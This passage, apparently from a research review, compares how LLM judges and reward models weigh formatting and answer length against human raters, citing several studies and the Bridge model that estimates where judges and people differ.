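Two annotators can't establish that. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points, which treats the 60 verdicts as if they were independent. It allows for luck in the verdicts, but not for the possibility that these two people have unusual tastes. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what two people choosing at random would manage. One of them also knew what the study was for. Random ordering doesn't hide the hypothesis from a rater who can see which answer has the bullet points. (A third volunteer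 chose the first response in all 30 pairs. Soumik reasonably excluded these answers as careless, but no judge in the study had a stronger position bias.)

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or the use of lists. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases. The four reward models in the study preferred lists as often as the human majority did. Taking a majority exaggerates a common preference. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, the majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. Even so, these participants evidently liked lists far more than Soumik's annotators liked markdown.

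The French votes suggest a weaker preference. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much each feature raised an answer's odds of winning, after allowing for which model wrote it. Using one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 19% when they considered only formatting, and by 11% when they also included length and language. With an 11% rise, the answer with more bold text would win an otherwise even contest 52.6% of the time. Lists had no significant effect in the fuller analysis. The answers in these votes differ in many ways at once, so formatting is less likely to decide the result than in a pair with identical content.

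People therefore seem to like formatting too. How much less they like it than LLM judges do is still uncertain.

### How a taste for length reaches a judge

The same French votes show a slight preference for longer answers, with odds 8.3% higher per standard deviation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest length effect in human preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers and that some ask for them, so neither result shows that people like length for its own sake.

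A reward model can learn this preference and exaggerate it. It gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until

P(people prefer answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, matches the choices in the data as closely as possible. Suppose that people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The model then learns to give the longer one ln(55/45), or 0.2, more reward. That reproduces the human frequency exactly. But anyone who uses the model as a judge takes the answer with the higher reward, which is now the longer one every time. A 55% tendency has become a rule, although the reward model learned people's taste perfectly.

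Real data have imbalances of this kind. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples used to train their four reward models and found that when only one of two answers had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and that training chatbots on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight imbalance. It also describes how training can favor longer answers even if people don't prefer them. When the reward comes from a checklist, most of the points may go to things an answer should include, and longer answers include more of them.

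In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the models preferred padded answers in 60.1% of cases, and length was one of the two features on which the LLM judges differed most from people. Across all five features, the correlation with preference averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Part of that gap may come from the amplification just described, because the comparison counts any difference in reward, however small, as a preference.

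Newer judges vary a lot in how much they favour longer answers. Soumik had five judges compare 50 short answers with versions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded, mostly with filler, from 64 to 178 words on average. The net preference for the longer version was 0.44 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude. Claude's figure amounts to six pairs out of 50, so it may be chance. All five judges, including the two with negative scores, nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut off at 40% of its length. No human raters judged the length pairs.

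*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy solutions to school mathematics problems, while some newer ones had overcorrected and penalised them.

*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no length bias, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is hard to believe, because chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 with 2,391 pairs, and even a fair judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer. The result may reflect how the researchers calculated the correlation more than how the judges treat length.

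### Bridge, a model of the difference between judges and people

Tests with rewritten answers cover one feature at a time. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model called Bridge that estimates many differences at once from ordinary answers. Its main equation is

Z^l = βZ^h + γᵀX.

Z^h is people's underlying score for an answer or, in a pairwise comparison, how much better they find one answer than the other. Z^l is the judge's equivalent. β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human one. X lists features of the answer, such as its length, and γ is the extra weight the judge puts on each.

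Nobody can observe either score directly, so the researchers work backwards from the verdicts.

1. They find the probability that the judge gives each verdict, either from its token probabilities or by sampling 50 verdicts with reasoning.
2. They convert these probabilities into Z^l. If there are only two possible verdicts, Z^l is simply the log-odds.
3. They rearrange the equation to Z^h = (Z^l − γᵀX)/β, and find the values of β and γ that best predict the verdicts people actually gave.

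If a judge with β = 1 and γ = −0.5 for length is equally likely to choose either of two answers (Z^l = 0), and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the human score is 0 + 0.5. Ignoring ties, people would then choose the longer answer 62% of the time.

γ is positive when the judge gives a feature more weight than people do, negative when it gives the feature less, and zero when the weights are equal. So γ can be zero even when the feature affects the judge's score. If length adds 0.3 to both people's score and the judge's, for example, Z^h already includes the whole effect.

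Maia Polo and colleagues applied the model to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and two judges fine-tuned for grading. They used 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, where people score single answers against detailed criteria. The table shows the features that differed significantly for at least three judges, after correction for multiple tests.

| Data | Feature | γ across the six judges | Judges with a significant difference | Who values it more |
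|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | 6 | People |
| Chatbot Arena | Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | 6 | People |
| Chatbot Arena | Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 | 6 | Judges |
| BigGen Bench | Length | −0.83 to −0.39 | 6 | People |
| BigGen Bench | Positive sentiment | −0.31 to −0.12 | 5 | People |
| BigGen Bench | Code blocks | +0.07 to +0.22 | 4 | Judges |
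| BigGen Bench | Writing quality | −0.38 to −0.02 | 3 | People |
| BigGen Bench | Structural elements | +0.11 to +0.35 | 3 | Judges |
| BigGen Bench | Compound sentiment | +0.06 to +0.27 | 3 | Judges |

The formatting results agree with Soumik's, since judges valued bold text more than Chatbot Arena's users did. The sentiment results are harder to interpret because two related measures give opposite results.

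In both datasets, people favored longer answers more strongly than every LLM judge did, which contradicts the usual view of these judges. This was true even of GPT-4-Turbo, the main judge of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which introduced a length correction on the assumption that its judge favored long answers too much.

The prompts may have contributed. The three judges that reasoned first on Chatbot Arena were instructed to consider whether an answer was concise, an instruction the site's users didn't have. But the three GPT models' prompt didn't mention conciseness, and their γ for length was also negative.

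Differences in the answers could explain why Bridge's results differ from those of the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The long answers in the experiment contained padding, while long answers on Chatbot Arena often contain more information. People may value extra information more than model judges do and also mark down filler more readily. Bridge can't separate these two effects because it uses unaltered answers and its length feature includes both information and filler.

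Each judge's γ is on its own scale, so the −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano and the −0.54 for GPT-4.1 don't show that the smaller model is four times as far from people. A judge with more extreme probabilities will have larger values of both β and γ. It can also be hard to separate the effects of related features. In one check, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers. The estimate for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the estimate for lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The judge may actually have penalised lists as well, but the result for bold text could still partly reflect other formatting that tends to come with it.

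No difference was significant on technical questions from Chatbot Arena. This fits the idea that judges and people differ mainly in matters of taste, but it could also be because there were fewer questions to analyse.

### When removing a preference widens the gap

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a preference from a judge can make it less like people. Suppose that people and a judge both add 0.3 for a longer answer, so γ in the equation is zero. If a developer considers this a bias and trains it out of the judge, people still add 0.3 but the judge adds nothing, so γ becomes −0.3. Between two answers that differ only in length, people choose the longer one 57% of the time and the corrected judge 50%.

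Bharadwaj and colleagues saw this happen when they trained their reward models on extra examples in which the worse answer had the exaggerated feature. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vague answers, which they had liked much more than people did, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where they had matched people to begin with. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result for length bias. Two methods of suppressing it lowered overall accuracy in predicting human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

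A judge can also agree with people more often without losing its preference for markdown. Soumik's most successful method combined swapping the answer order, a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the model's net preference for markdown went from 0.68 to 0.73.

Whether a developer should remove a shared preference depends on what the judge is for. A judge that predicts which answers users will like should keep their preference for bold text, but a judge of factual accuracy shouldn't, even if every human rater has it. Adjusting for style doesn't necessarily make a ranking a better measure of quality. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. Comparisons with outside benchmarks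 gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better, so they recommend publishing both rankings.
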